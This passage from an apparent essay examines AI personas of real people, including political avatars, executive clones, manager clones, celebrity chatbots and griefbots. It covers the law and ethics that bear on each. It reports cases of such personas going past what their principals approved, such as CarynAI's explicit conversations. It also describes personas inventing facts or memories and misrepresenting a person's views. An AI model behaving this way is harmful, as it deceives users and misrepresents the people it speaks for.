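Sewards read every conversation, which was possible with thousands but would be very slow with 30,000. A larger campaign could use software to pick out every sentence in which the bot commits the candidate to something, and have staff compare those sentences with her published platform. It could also publish the bot's answers, with anything that identifies the voter removed, so that reporters and rivals could check them for inconsistent promises. Few campaigns will welcome this, but candidates already accept such scrutiny of anything they say at a public meeting.

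### What voters confide

The bots also collect information from voters. The Dean Machine greets visitors with the message that "Clark is listening" and urges them not to hold back, saying their concerns are shaping the campaign. Dean promised in a press release that he and his team would review what people wrote. According to NPR, campaigns use text bots to learn what individual voters want from their representatives, then use the answers to shape later messages.

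Listening to voters is part of a politician's job, and a tally showing that 400 people asked about the clinic harms none of them. The individual conversations are more sensitive. A man who tells the avatar that his mother has dialysis three times a week has revealed her medical condition and what would frighten him into voting. The Dean Machine required no login or personal details, so visitors had some anonymity. With a text bot, the campaign already has the voter's phone number and can link it to whatever he says.

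When a voter tells a candidate's avatar something, her staff and the avatar's vendor may read it, though he probably thinks he is telling the candidate. Convos, one such vendor, told NPR that it aimed to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026, so a voter might reasonably wonder whether what he tells one campaign will help another. If a committee runs the avatar, the candidate may never hear what he said, even if the avatar sounds like her.

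Telling the voter that he is talking to an AI isn't enough. He should also be told who will read the conversation and what they will use it for, before the bot invites him to open up. A campaign could reasonably keep totals and answer his question without asking for anything more. It should get his separate agreement before using his mother's dialysis to choose which messages to send him, and it shouldn't put her details in a voter file at all, since she never spoke to the bot.

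An MP's office should be stricter still. Constituents who told AI Mark about their housing problems were asking for help from someone whose job is to give it, and many of them may support another party. Sewards' office needs their details to deal with the landlord or the council, but has no good reason to pass them to the people running his next campaign.

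## When someone else runs the persona of an executive or celebrity

Mark Sewards agreed to AI Mark and read every conversation it had. Executives and celebrities often leave that review to a company, which may also write the persona's instructions and keep some of the revenue. The company's interests can differ from those of the person whose voice it uses and those of the audience. A campaign manager at least wants the candidate to win, but a platform that charges fans by the minute earns more from long conversations, even if they embarrass the celebrity and do the fan no good.

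### The clone on the earnings call

Listed companies usually hold a quarterly call in which executives present results and take questions from financial analysts. On 24 April 2026, an AI clone of Sam Sidhu, chief executive of the Pennsylvania bank Customers Bancorp, spent nearly half an hour of such a call discussing loans, deposits and AI. Sidhu told the analysts only afterwards that the clone had been speaking. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026), the finance chief then stressed that his own presentation "was me the whole time", and the analyst Kelly Motta said she was "still recovering from the shock".

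Sidhu's claim that this was a first for a public company's earnings call is doubtful. Quartz reports that Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, used a digital double for parts of an earnings call. The payments company Klarna also had an avatar of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, present quarterly results, but it introduced itself as an avatar.

The stunt suited both the bank and Sidhu. He used the call to preview a larger deal with OpenAI (Banking Dive), and he told CNBC that the two companies might build products for OpenAI to sell to other banks (Quartz, 2026). The analysts lost fairly little, because the clone read a script and the real Sidhu took their questions. In *The Power of Voice* (2012), Mayew and Venkatachalam ran emotion-detecting software on recordings of earnings calls and found that managers' voices under questioning gave some information about their companies' later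 performance. Analysts would lose that information if a clone also took the questions.

Still, the only reason to wait half an hour before telling them was the surprise. Had the call taken place in the EU after 2 August, the bank would have had to disclose the clone no later than the first time listeners heard it. (The bank's shares fell 4 per cent that day and recovered the next trading day, but it had also just reported its results, so the fall isn't evidence of what investors thought of the clone.)

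### When a clone improvises to investors

The main American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, set out in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. In connection with the purchase or sale of a security, nobody may make an untrue statement of a material fact or leave out a material fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The rule makes no exception for statements in a synthetic voice, so if Sidhu's script had contained a false deposit figure, having the clone deliver it would not have been an excuse.

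Suppose instead that the clone had taken questions, and an analyst had asked whether any large depositors were leaving. One had given notice the day before, but the clone had no record of this and replied that deposits were stable.

An investor who sued would first have to show who made the statement. In *Janus* (2011), as the law firm Cooley explains, the US Supreme Court held that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over a statement, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. Although nobody at the bank chose these words, the bank put the clone on the call and could have had it read only from a script, so the bank is most likely the maker. Sidhu might be one too, because the court also regarded attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement, and everyone on the call would have thought the answer was his.

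The investor would then have to prove that the defendant meant to deceive or was reckless. This is harder, because the model has no intentions and the humans didn't know what it would reply. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, the American markets regulator, asked in a speech how fraud laws apply to machines (SEC, 2024). He distinguished between harm that someone programs deliberately, harm they could have predicted, and harm that nobody could have predicted. A company that lets a language model improvise in front of investors can hardly claim that nobody could have predicted false answers, since these models are well known to make things up. A court might well call that reckless, but it would be a new question.

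Forecasts get more protection. Under section 78u-5 of the U.S. Code, a private plaintiff cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement, such as an earnings projection, if the speaker identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. For a spoken forecast, the speaker can refer listeners to a written document with the detailed warnings, and a clone could easily recite that referral.

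Even without the warnings, to win, the plaintiff must prove that the person who made the forecast knew it was false. If a company made it, he must prove that an executive officer made or approved it knowing it was false. In the 1999 *Advanta* case, a federal appeals court applied this requirement to forecasts by a corporate spokesperson, according to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* (1999).

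Under this rule, a company could be safer with a clone that invents forecasts than with a chief executive who lies, though both would mislead investors equally. If Sidhu forecasts record profits while knowing that the bank is heading for a loss, he and the bank can be liable. If his clone makes up the same forecast, no officer has approved it, so the plaintiff may be unable to prove what the statute requires. But this protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC could still bring a case. It also doesn't cover statements about the present, such as the one about deposits.

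A clone that talks to investors one at a time raises a different problem, because it could give some of them important information before others. The SEC adopted Regulation FD in 2000 to stop companies from doing this. A company that reveals material non-public information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must also make it public, simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it wasn't. Under eCFR's *Definitions*, "promptly" means as soon as reasonably practicable after a senior official learns of the disclosure, and no later than 24 hours afterwards or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

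If a clone told a fund manager that the bank was losing a depositor, the disclosure would probably count as unintentional, because no human knew about it at the time. The deadline would then run only from when a senior official found out. A company that never reads its clone's conversations might therefore never face a deadline, which gives companies a bad incentive not to look. A company that wants to behave well should read the conversations anyway, or have a human answer questions, as Sidhu and Yuan did.

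### A chief executive for every employee and caller

Meta is building a photorealistic AI version of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for employees to talk to, according to a Financial Times report cited in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead the…* (Burleigh, 2026). Quartz reports that Meta is training the AI on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and current thinking about strategy, and that Zuckerberg is helping to train and test it.

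Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so his interests and the company's are unusually close. The employees' interests are at greater risk. An engineer who asks the avatar whether her project has a future may get his real opinion, a polite guess, or whatever the company wants her to believe. If it tells her something that investors don't know, she could commit insider trading by selling her shares. The avatar would also be a very good way to find out what staff think, because they may complain to it more freely than they would to Zuckerberg, without knowing whether their own managers will read the transcript.

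Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that customers who called a Klarna hotline reached an AI version of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. A caller complaining about a late fee wants the fee refunded, and will probably feel that he has taken his complaint directly to the chief executive. Klarna gets feedback at low cost and some publicity, and Siemiatkowski gets a reputation for being accessible without taking the calls himself.

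If the persona tells the caller that it has cancelled the fee, Klarna should honour the cancellation. *Moffatt* held an airline responsible for an ordinary chatbot's mistake about fares, and a customer has even better reason to rely on the voice of the chief executive, who has the power to cancel a fee. If Klarna doesn't want the persona to have that power, the persona should tell callers that it can only pass complaints on.

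### What managers and workers expect from a manager's clone

Chief executives usually have enough power to get a bad persona withdrawn, but middle managers may not. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers to study what both groups expect from "manager clone agents", which imitate a particular manager and do some of the manager's work. They presented their paper, *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction.

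The method is called design fiction. Participants described real occasions when a manager's presence or absence had made a difference, and imagined a clone in the manager's place. Each then spent 15 minutes writing a short story about a workplace with clones, and the others responded to it as if they were managers or workers in the story. Hu and colleagues looked for recurring themes in the stories and discussions. The workshops didn't test a working clone, so the results are evidence only of what people hope and fear. Workers may also have held back with managers in the room, although the researchers rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge the managers' ideas.

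The participants thought a clone could be useful for attending a meeting during a family emergency, passing on instructions without distorting them, approving expense claims, or giving advice to more people than a manager has time for. Some thought that workers would ask a clone questions they wouldn't dare ask their boss.

Participants in Hu and colleagues' study expected workers to trust a manager's clone because they already trusted the manager, which the study calls borrowed credibility. One manager thought a clone would carry more weight in a meeting than an assistant would, because it is "your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information". That assumption is generous, since a language model can also distort information. Borrowed credibility also explains why a company might prefer to deliver its messages through a manager's clone rather than a memo from head office.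 Quartz goes further than the study and claims that a clone loses its credibility the moment it says something the real boss never would, and that neither the clone nor the boss may get it back. Participants feared something similar, but nobody measured whether it happens.

Participants disagreed about who should take the blame for a clone's mistakes. A manager imagined coming back from an absence to find that he had "carried a lot of blame for things your agent said". A worker expected to be the one who suffered if she followed the clone's advice and it turned out badly. Another manager was comfortable with a clone "clarifying what's already there" but not with one "creating new responses". Like a celebrity whose persona improvises, she worried that people would take the clone's words for her own.

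Workers also worried about losing time with the manager. One explained that weekly updates and casual chats were her chance to make a good impression and win a promotion. A clone may pass on every word of her update, but she can't build a relationship with it, and the manager may never form an impression of her. Another asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him. People disagreed even about routine tasks. A vice president considered inducting new staff repetitive and fully replaceable, while a worker with less than two years' experience wanted a real person to do it.

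Whether a clone serves the manager, the company or the worker depends largely on who can edit its instructions. Suppose a team leader privately argues against a pay freeze, but the personnel department tells her clone to present it as fair. When a member of her team asks the clone what she thinks, it replies, "I believe this is the right decision for all of us." The company gets fewer complaints, but the worker is misled about who is on his side. The team leader loses his respect if he learns that the clone misrepresented her views, and otherwise gets the blame for a policy she opposed.

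Hu and colleagues recommend letting workers exclude clones from certain settings, such as performance reviews, without needing the manager's approval each time. They also want workers to have access to records of their conversations with clones so they can contest errors. Both proposals would help the worker in this example, at least after the fact. They further recommend that managers remain responsible for decisions made in their names. This is sensible when managers control their own clones, but it would be unfair to the team leader, who didn't write the line about pay and may not know it exists. Whoever controls the prompt should be responsible, and the team leader should be able to see every instruction her clone receives and remove any that attribute opinions to her.

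### CarynAI and the price of a minute

In May 2023 a start-up called Forever Voices launched CarynAI, a voice chatbot of the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie. Fans paid a dollar a minute to talk to what the company marketed as a virtual girlfriend. The chatbot earned more than $70,000 in its first week of testing, according to Fortune. Reporters soon found that it would hold sexually explicit conversations. Marjorie told Insider that it seemed to have gone rogue and that her team was working to stop it.

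She had agreed to a persona that people would pay to flirt with, so she had clearly permitted some flirting, but by her account she hadn't permitted the explicit conversations. Nobody had to instruct the persona to be explicit, because language models tend to go along with what users want, and many of these users wanted sex. "Rogue" therefore makes the outcome sound more mysterious than it was. Someone had to step in to prevent it, but the company charged by the minute and earned more the longer users stayed, which gave it a reason not to hurry.

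Marjorie also earned money from the persona, so her interests partly aligned with the company's. But she had more to lose if CarynAI damaged her reputation, because the company could move on to another influencer. The fans' interests differed from both. A lonely man paying a dollar a minute may get exactly what he asked for and still be worse off after a month.

Supervising such a persona can also conflict with its users' privacy. Marjorie later described reading conversations in which CarynAI had played along with fans' disturbing fantasies. She could hardly have checked what it was saying in her name without reading the transcripts, but fans might not have expected her to read what they told it. Fans should know beforehand that the real person may read their conversations, and so should voters who confide in a candidate's avatar. Some will then say less, which may be a good thing.

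### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Two years later, Epic Games added an AI version of Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. Players could recruit him to their team and talk to him aloud. Google's Gemini model generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones. Jones, the actor who made the character famous, had died in September 2024. His family gave permission and said he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the voice. Players quickly got Vader to swear, and Epic released a fix.

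This is a borderline case because the persona speaks as a fictional character in a real man's voice. Nobody consults it to learn what Jones thought, and Vader makes no claim about Jones when he threatens to crush a player's enemies, so the persona doesn't need to reflect Jones's opinions. The voice can still embarrass his family. They had agreed to a villain in a game that many children play, but presumably not to one who swore at those children. Whether a family should be able to consent for a dead relative is a separate question.

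The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected for a different reason. It filed a charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, with the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between American employers and unions. The union supported the right of its members and their estates to control digital replicas, but complained that the company had replaced union members' work with AI voices without notice or bargaining. Other actors had voiced Vader in video games by imitating Jones, and a persona that can speak any line in Jones's voice leaves little work for them.

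Jones's family could permit the use of his voice, but it couldn't give up those actors' right to bargain. Asking only about the sponsor, the represented person and the audience can miss this, because all three may have been happy with Vader. The charge was an allegation, not a ruling, but it was right to distinguish permission to use a voice from permission to replace other people's work.

### Praise the celebrity never gave

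Celebrities make much of their money from advertising, and a persona could advertise constantly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its Endorsement Guides how deceptive advertising law applies to endorsements. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions, findings, beliefs or experience. Advertisers may reword it, unless the advertisement implies that the words are the endorser's own, but they may not distort her opinion. If an advertisement represents that she uses the product, she must have been using it when she gave the endorsement.

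Suppose a singer has a contract with a headphone company, and a fan asks her persona which headphones to buy. The persona replies, "I wear these on every tour, and they're the most comfortable I've ever had." The persona has never worn headphones, so it can honestly report only the singer's opinions and experience. If she has told the company that she likes the sound but finds them heavy, the reply misrepresents her, even if she has approved the persona and the fan knows it's an AI.

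The persona could safely rephrase things she has told the company. It could say that she likes the sound and that the company pays her, without elaborating. The FTC expects advertisers to disclose connections that would affect how much weight people give an endorsement, and a fan would want to know about the contract. For anything she hasn't commented on, such as the battery, the persona could give the manufacturer's figure and say where it came from. Advertisers may use a celebrity's endorsement only while they have good reason to believe she still holds the view, so the company also needs to ask her again from time to time. Otherwise, a persona built from old interviews could go on praising a product she gave up years ago.

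The Guides explain how the FTC interprets the law and aren't binding. A binding FTC rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to create celebrity testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the celebrity has used a product or what her experience of it was. Businesses that knowingly break the rule face civil penalties. A sponsor whose persona invents an experience might claim it didn't know, but that is less convincing once the inventions have been in its logs for a month. The singer could be liable too, because under the Guides endorsers can be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive. She therefore has a financial reason, as well as pride, to insist on seeing what her persona recommends.

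Not all praise is an endorsement in this sense. If the persona tells a fan that it loves a café in Lisbon, and nobody has a commercial interest in the café, the FTC has no reason to object. But the fan may still go there because of the recommendation, even though the singer has never tasted the coffee.

### What a replica contract has to specify

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, limits how performers and other workers can sign away the use of a "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-generated version of their voice or likeness. A clause allowing a replica in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions: it lets the replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica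 terms nor a union agreement that covers replicas.

Because all three conditions must hold, a vague clause can still be enforceable if the performer had a lawyer. The law protects a young actor who signs a contract allowing "any use in any medium" without advice, but a star whose lawyer negotiated the same words may be bound by them. The legislature presumably expected a lawyer to insist on more specific terms, as a good one would. The law covers voices and visual likenesses, so it offers little to someone whose persona communicates only in text.

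"A conversational character in a video game" describes the use of a voice reasonably well, but an actor who reads it still doesn't know what the character will say. AB 2602 was designed mainly for performances with a script, or one the producer will write, such as a replica acting in a scene. A persona generates its lines in answer to strangers, so a useful contract for it would have to list the subjects it may discuss, the products it may recommend and the kinds of conversation it must refuse.

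The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed hadn't licensed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to advance it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

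The bill mainly targets unauthorised replicas, but its licensing rules would also affect authorised personas. The version introduced in 2025 limited a living adult's licence to ten years and required a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Unlike AB 2602, it had no exception for people with lawyers. A time limit is valuable because a singer of 22 can't know what she will want an AI to say as her at 40. The bill would not settle how specific the description has to be for a persona that holds conversations.

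### How far permission reaches

Sidhu could approve his clone's remarks line by line. Marjorie could approve only a kind of conversation, because nobody could have shown her the thousands of replies in advance. Her signature still counts as consent to some of them, since otherwise no one could permit a conversational persona at all. But treating it as consent to everything would be far too generous to the sponsor.

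Agency law's idea of implied authority is a reasonable guide. The represented person has implicitly permitted words she never saw if she would have expected the persona to say things of that sort, given what the sponsor told her and what she saw when she tried it. A singer who agrees to a persona for talking about her songs has implicitly agreed to ordinary remarks about them, but not to an opinion on abortion, even if a model could predict hers correctly. The more a statement could harm her, or the more a listener might risk by relying on it, the clearer her agreement should be. Endorsements, political opinions, sexual talk and promises of money should each need her explicit approval.

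Her permission determines what the sponsor may do with her voice, not what the audience may rely on. The Klarna customer should get his late fee back even if Siemiatkowski never agreed to let the persona cancel fees. Siemiatkowski can reasonably demand that Klarna correct the mistake publicly so that people don't think he made it.

Permission can also run out. If a sponsor sees in its logs that a persona has begun to discuss something new, it should show the represented person a sample and ask whether she objects, much as Danaher and Nyholm would require fresh consent for a new use. She then knows what the persona says, and if she lets it continue, its statements become harder for her to disown. This is fair only if she can stop the persona. If a contract lets the sponsor run it for years over her objections, her early permission becomes closer to a sale, and the sponsor should have to tell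 the audience that she no longer endorses the persona.

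## Whose interests count after death

A singer who dislikes what her persona says can complain, withdraw her permission or tell reporters that it doesn't speak for her. After she dies, she can do none of this, and any authority she gave an agent ends too. Other people decide what the persona says in her name. They may love her, but they also have their own wishes. Whether they owe anything to her, and not just to the people who miss her, depends partly on an old philosophical dispute.

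### Whether anyone can harm the dead

Many people feel that someone wrongs a dead woman herself by slandering her or ignoring her will. Yet harm normally makes someone worse off, and a dead person isn't around to be worse off. Philosophers who discuss this usually leave aside the possibility of an afterlife.

Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that people can be harmed after they die. He regarded harm as a setback to someone's interests, and people have interests in things they never experience. Suppose that after Feinberg's death an enemy forges documents to show that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist. Feinberg wanted to have a good name, not just to believe he had one, and the forgery ruins it. If the same forgery had circulated abroad during his lifetime and he had never heard of it, most people would say that it harmed him. Feinberg saw no reason why his death should change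 that.

This leaves the question of who suffers the harm, and when. George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that nobody can harm a corpse, but events after a person's death can be a misfortune for the person who was once alive. This doesn't require causes to work backwards. If the world had blown up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would have been true throughout Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, a betrayal after a woman's death makes it true that, while she lived, something she cared about was going to fail.

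Ernest Partridge had already argued against posthumous interests in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981). He held that an interest needs someone to whom things can matter, and that nothing matters to the dead. Someone who agrees with him can accept Pitcher's point about Reagan and reply that being the second-to-last president did Reagan no harm. Partridge still thought that living people have good reason to maintain a practice of keeping promises to the dead and respecting their reputations, because they care about what will happen after they themselves die.

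Suppose a woman wrote in her diary that she never wanted a machine to imitate her. Her son secretly builds a griefbot from her emails, talks to it for a year and deletes it. On Feinberg's and Pitcher's view he harmed her, though perhaps only slightly, and his own need might outweigh the harm. On Partridge's view he didn't harm her, but he broke a rule that protects the living. Since a secret breach doesn't shake anybody's confidence in the rule, Partridge's view has more trouble explaining what the son did wrong. The Common Reader's *What Do We Owe Our Dead?* mentions another approach, from Aristotle, on which our treatment of the dead reflects our own character. On this approach, the son could be disloyal even if his mother lost nothing.

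When the dead person's wishes are known, the two views will usually lead to the same advice. They differ more when she left no instructions, and most people so far have left none. Feinberg's view requires the family to work out what she cared about, which may favour making a griefbot. A grandmother who would have done anything to console her grandchildren, for example, perhaps had a stronger interest in consoling them than in an accurate likeness. On Partridge's view, the question is which default rule living people would want, and researchers could at least ask them.

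### Three parties and three invented services

Griefbots often involve more people than the mourner and the person who died. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) distinguish the "data donor", whose messages and recordings go into the griefbot, the "data recipient", who holds that material after the donor's death, and the "service interactant", who talks to the griefbot. One person can be both recipient and interactant. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented three companies to show how these people's interests can conflict, and they say the services all three offer are already technically and legally possible.

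The first company, MaNana, simulates dead grandmothers. Bianca lost her grandmother Laura seven years ago and is no longer grieving, but she misses her. She can't afford €50 a month for the paid version, so she uploads Laura's texts and voice messages to the free one, which comes with advertisements. While making carbonara from Laura's recipe, she calls the griefbot, which advises her in Laura's voice to order a portion from a delivery service. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother. She wants to say a proper goodbye, but MaNana lets users delete only their own accounts, not the griefbots.

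The advertisement exploits Bianca's trust, as a coach's double does when it uses a client's distress to sell something. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think it also violates Laura's dignity, which she keeps after death. They draw on Öhman and Floridi, who compare a dead person's data to a corpse and would apply rules like those museums follow for human remains. Öhman and Floridi would also ban people from recreating relatives who hadn't consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unworkable, partly because a company could hardly verify a dead person's consent. They would instead have the company ask users questions such as whether they ever discussed how the person wanted to be remembered. These questions would give the dead little protection, since a user who has already gathered her grandmother's voice messages is unlikely to stop because of a question on a screen. Hollanek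 and Nowaczyk-Basińska also propose a dignified way to retire a griefbot on request or after a long period without use, which would help Bianca more.

In the second scenario, the donor has consented to everything. Anna, who is dying, spends months uploading recordings to an app called Paren't and correcting its answers so that her eight-year-old son, Sam, can keep talking to her. Her husband, John, agrees and introduces Sam to the griefbot after the funeral. When Sam refers to his mother in the past tense, it corrects him and says she will always be there. Later it starts describing an in-person meeting.

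Anna's consent protects her own interests, but it doesn't establish whether the app is good for Sam. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska found almost no research on children who use AI while grieving, and they would restrict such services to adults. They consider the ethicist Lindemann's proposal to regulate griefbots as medical devices too restrictive. They also consider it too narrow, because it would cover only griefbots meant to help with grief and would therefore exclude MaNana, which sells companionship and entertainment.

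The third company, Stay, lets people prepare a griefbot of themselves. Henry, 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes one for his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, and pays for twenty years. A few days after his funeral, they each get an email with a link. Simon prefers to grieve in his own way and ignores it, so the system sends him reminders, some written by the griefbot. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting, then exhausting, and feels guilty about stopping. When she asks the company to deactivate the griefbot, it refuses because its contract was with Henry.

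If Feinberg is right, Henry has an interest in his griefbot that survives him. But his interest in speaking to his children doesn't oblige them to listen for twenty years. If he had left a letter, they could have put it in a drawer. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore recommend "mutual consent", in which both the donor and the people who will talk to the griefbot must agree. If Henry had asked his children, Simon could have told him no while they were still able to discuss it.

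### What sixteen people wanted from a griefbot

The scenarios are fiction, and until recently hardly anyone had watched mourners use a griefbot. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did so at the University of Colorado Boulder in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*. They recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had each lost a relative or close friend, some within the past year and others more than 20 years before. Participants described the dead person's character and way of speaking, then chatted for about 20 minutes with each of two versions of the griefbot. The "reincarnation" spoke as the person ("I love tulips"), while the "representation" spoke about the person ("Her favourite flower was the tulip"). A researcher copied each message into GPT-4, lightly edited the reply and pasted it into the chat, which took 60 to 90 seconds per message.

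Manning and colleagues found that emotional fit mattered more to participants than factual accuracy. One man's griefbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and after that the man couldn't get back into the conversation. Another participant's grandmother would have called her "mija" but wouldn't have used the griefbot's other Spanish phrases. A third was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from.

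Despite this finding, mourners may still mind what a griefbot makes up. Participants had few chances to catch the model in a factual mistake, because it had only the information they had given it and they often asked about things they didn't know themselves. They were strict about accuracy of style where they could check it, such as in a greeting or a pet name.

Sometimes the relationship mattered more than warmth. One woman thought the detached third-person version was more like her grandmother, who had tended to talk at people rather than with them. The researchers hadn't known this. If a company made every griefbot affectionate, this woman's would have been less like her grandmother.

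The third-person version also failed to keep people at a distance. Several began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as speaking *about* their relative. One man told it, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path". When it answered in the third person, he briefly did the same, but was later drawn back into speaking to his grandfather directly. This suggests that switching from "I" to "she" may not remind listeners that a persona is guessing. However, Manning and colleagues didn't test what participants believed afterwards, and someone can call a machine "grandpa" while doubting its claims.

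Many participants worried about dependence on a griefbot, more often for others than for themselves. One feared that her brother, who was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him, would never stop questioning the bot. A single session can't show whether such fears are justified.

### Months of conversation and a scarf

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed people who had used personas for longer. They recruited 26 people in China through social media and required at least a month of use. Participants had used their personas for one month to two years, half of them for six months or less. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and rules for griefbot companies wouldn't cover people who tell an ordinary chatbot to be their father. One participant was 17, and her persona was of a celebrity she admired.

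Users shaped their griefbots a great deal. One woman gave hers warm memories of her grandmother but withheld private family matters. When another woman's griefbot didn't sound like her father, she told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose griefbot forgot things attributed this to his uncle's age.

Most participants reported some emotional relief. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the griefbot felt like being forgiven by her. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel better. Others valued having someone to talk to at any hour without wearing out their friends. Li and Lan recruited people from online communities that discuss digital mourning, and all of them had kept using a griefbot for at least a month, so the study probably missed those who tried one and hated it.

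Some users' memories changed. The woman who had corrected her father's griefbot said she was gradually forgetting how stern he had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. Another user showed her grandmother's griefbot an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that when it told her to wear her scarf, she had refused and wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this, and she told Li and Lan that she didn't know whether she had forgotten a real event or the griefbot had made it up.

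Unless someone had told the model the story of that day, it made up the scarf or guessed it from the picture. She couldn't ask her grandmother. Whoever took the photograph might know, but people don't usually check a remark like that, especially a tender one.

### Mnemonic distortion

In *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (*Philosophy & Technology*, November 2026), the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward argues that a griefbot's misrepresentations can become part of how someone remembers the dead person. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without griefbots. People already revise their picture of a dead parent by imagining his reactions or hearing a sister's version of events. The particular danger of a griefbot is that the user didn't write the new material and can't easily check it.

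Ward calls the main cause "boundary conflation". Some of a griefbot's answers repeat what the person wrote, some extend her views and some are invented, but all come in the same voice. Ward compares this to a biography of an author you know well. You recognise much of it as true, so you believe the parts that are new to you and can't tell that a few are made up. Accurate turns of phrase could therefore make a griefbot more misleading, because they make the rest of what it says more believable. Grief may also make people worse at checking the answers. Even people who want only closeness, not information, can be misled, since a man who asks his father's griefbot about today's news comes away with a belief about what his father would have thought.

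An experiment on witnesses gives this some support. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked most of them questions, some of them misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. The false memories were still there a week later. But the chatbot was designed to mislead, and the witnesses had no attachment to anyone in the video. A granddaughter's knowledge of her grandmother might protect her from false memories, but she also has more reason to want what she is told to be true.

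Li and Lan's interviews aren't enough to support Ward's argument. The interviewers didn't test anyone's memory, and the woman with the photograph was suspicious of the scarf. The scarf becomes a distortion in Ward's sense only if she later remembers the windy day as something that happened. The father's lost sternness is a different case, because his daughter chose to let it go. Families do this at funerals without software. A griefbot probably makes it easier by repeating the edited version every day, but nobody has compared mourners who use griefbots with mourners who don't.

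Ward thinks the risk depends on design, which seems right. When the woman shared her photograph, the griefbot could have asked what she remembered of that day. That would have kept the conversation going without inventing anything about her grandmother's life. A sensible rule would forbid a griefbot to describe past events that aren't in its archive, though this would be hard to enforce on a model that invents things fluently.

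### Comfort, truth and the dead person's character

The daughter who edited her father's griefbot wanted it to sound like him but be kinder than he had been, and it comforted her. His own wishes are hard to guess. He might have been glad for her to forget his temper, or he might have thought his strictness was the most important thing he gave her. If she has a brother who suffered more under their father, the brother could find the gentle version insulting. Manning and colleagues mention such conflicts as a subject for future research, since relatives often remember the same person differently.

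The problem is sharper with forgiveness. The woman who felt that her grandmother had forgiven her knew that it wasn't real, and her interview suggests that the griefbot did her good, so it would be harsh to object. But if her grandmother did not forgive easily, the griefbot granted forgiveness that was her grandmother's to give or refuse. A reply such as "You stayed with me, and you were exhausted" might have comforted the woman nearly as much, provided it was true, without deciding for her grandmother whether to forgive her.

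How much weight comfort deserves depends on what the griefbot is for. Psychologists speak of "continuing bonds", the ties that many mourners keep with the dead through memories, objects and imagined conversations. Krueger and Osler, in *Communing with the dead online*, argue that chatbots may help some people maintain these bonds through "habits of intimacy". *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead?* accepts that a griefbot might support such bonds but denies that talking to it continues the relationship. The philosopher Buben worries that these systems intensify a longing to replace the dead rather than remember them, and considers replacement disrespectful to the dead.

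A griefbot can shift from one to the other without anyone intending it. One of Li and Lan's participants sent his grandfather's griefbot new photographs of their village and came to feel that the relationship was going on "as if the deceased were still alive". This is somewhat like telling a gravestone the news, except that the griefbot replies with opinions. After a few years, it will have said far more about the grandson's adult life than his grandfather ever did.

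### A Confucian defence of impersonating the dead

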